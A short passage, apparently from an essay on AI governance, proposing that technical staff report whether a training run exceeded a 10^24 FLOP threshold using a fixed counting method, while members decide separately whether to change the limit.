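Drafters could at least separate the disputes. Technical staff would use a fixed counting method to report whether the run exceeded 10^24 FLOP, and the members would decide in a separate forum whether to change the limit for future runs. Brell's friends could still vote against a finding, but every party would already have the staff's figure.
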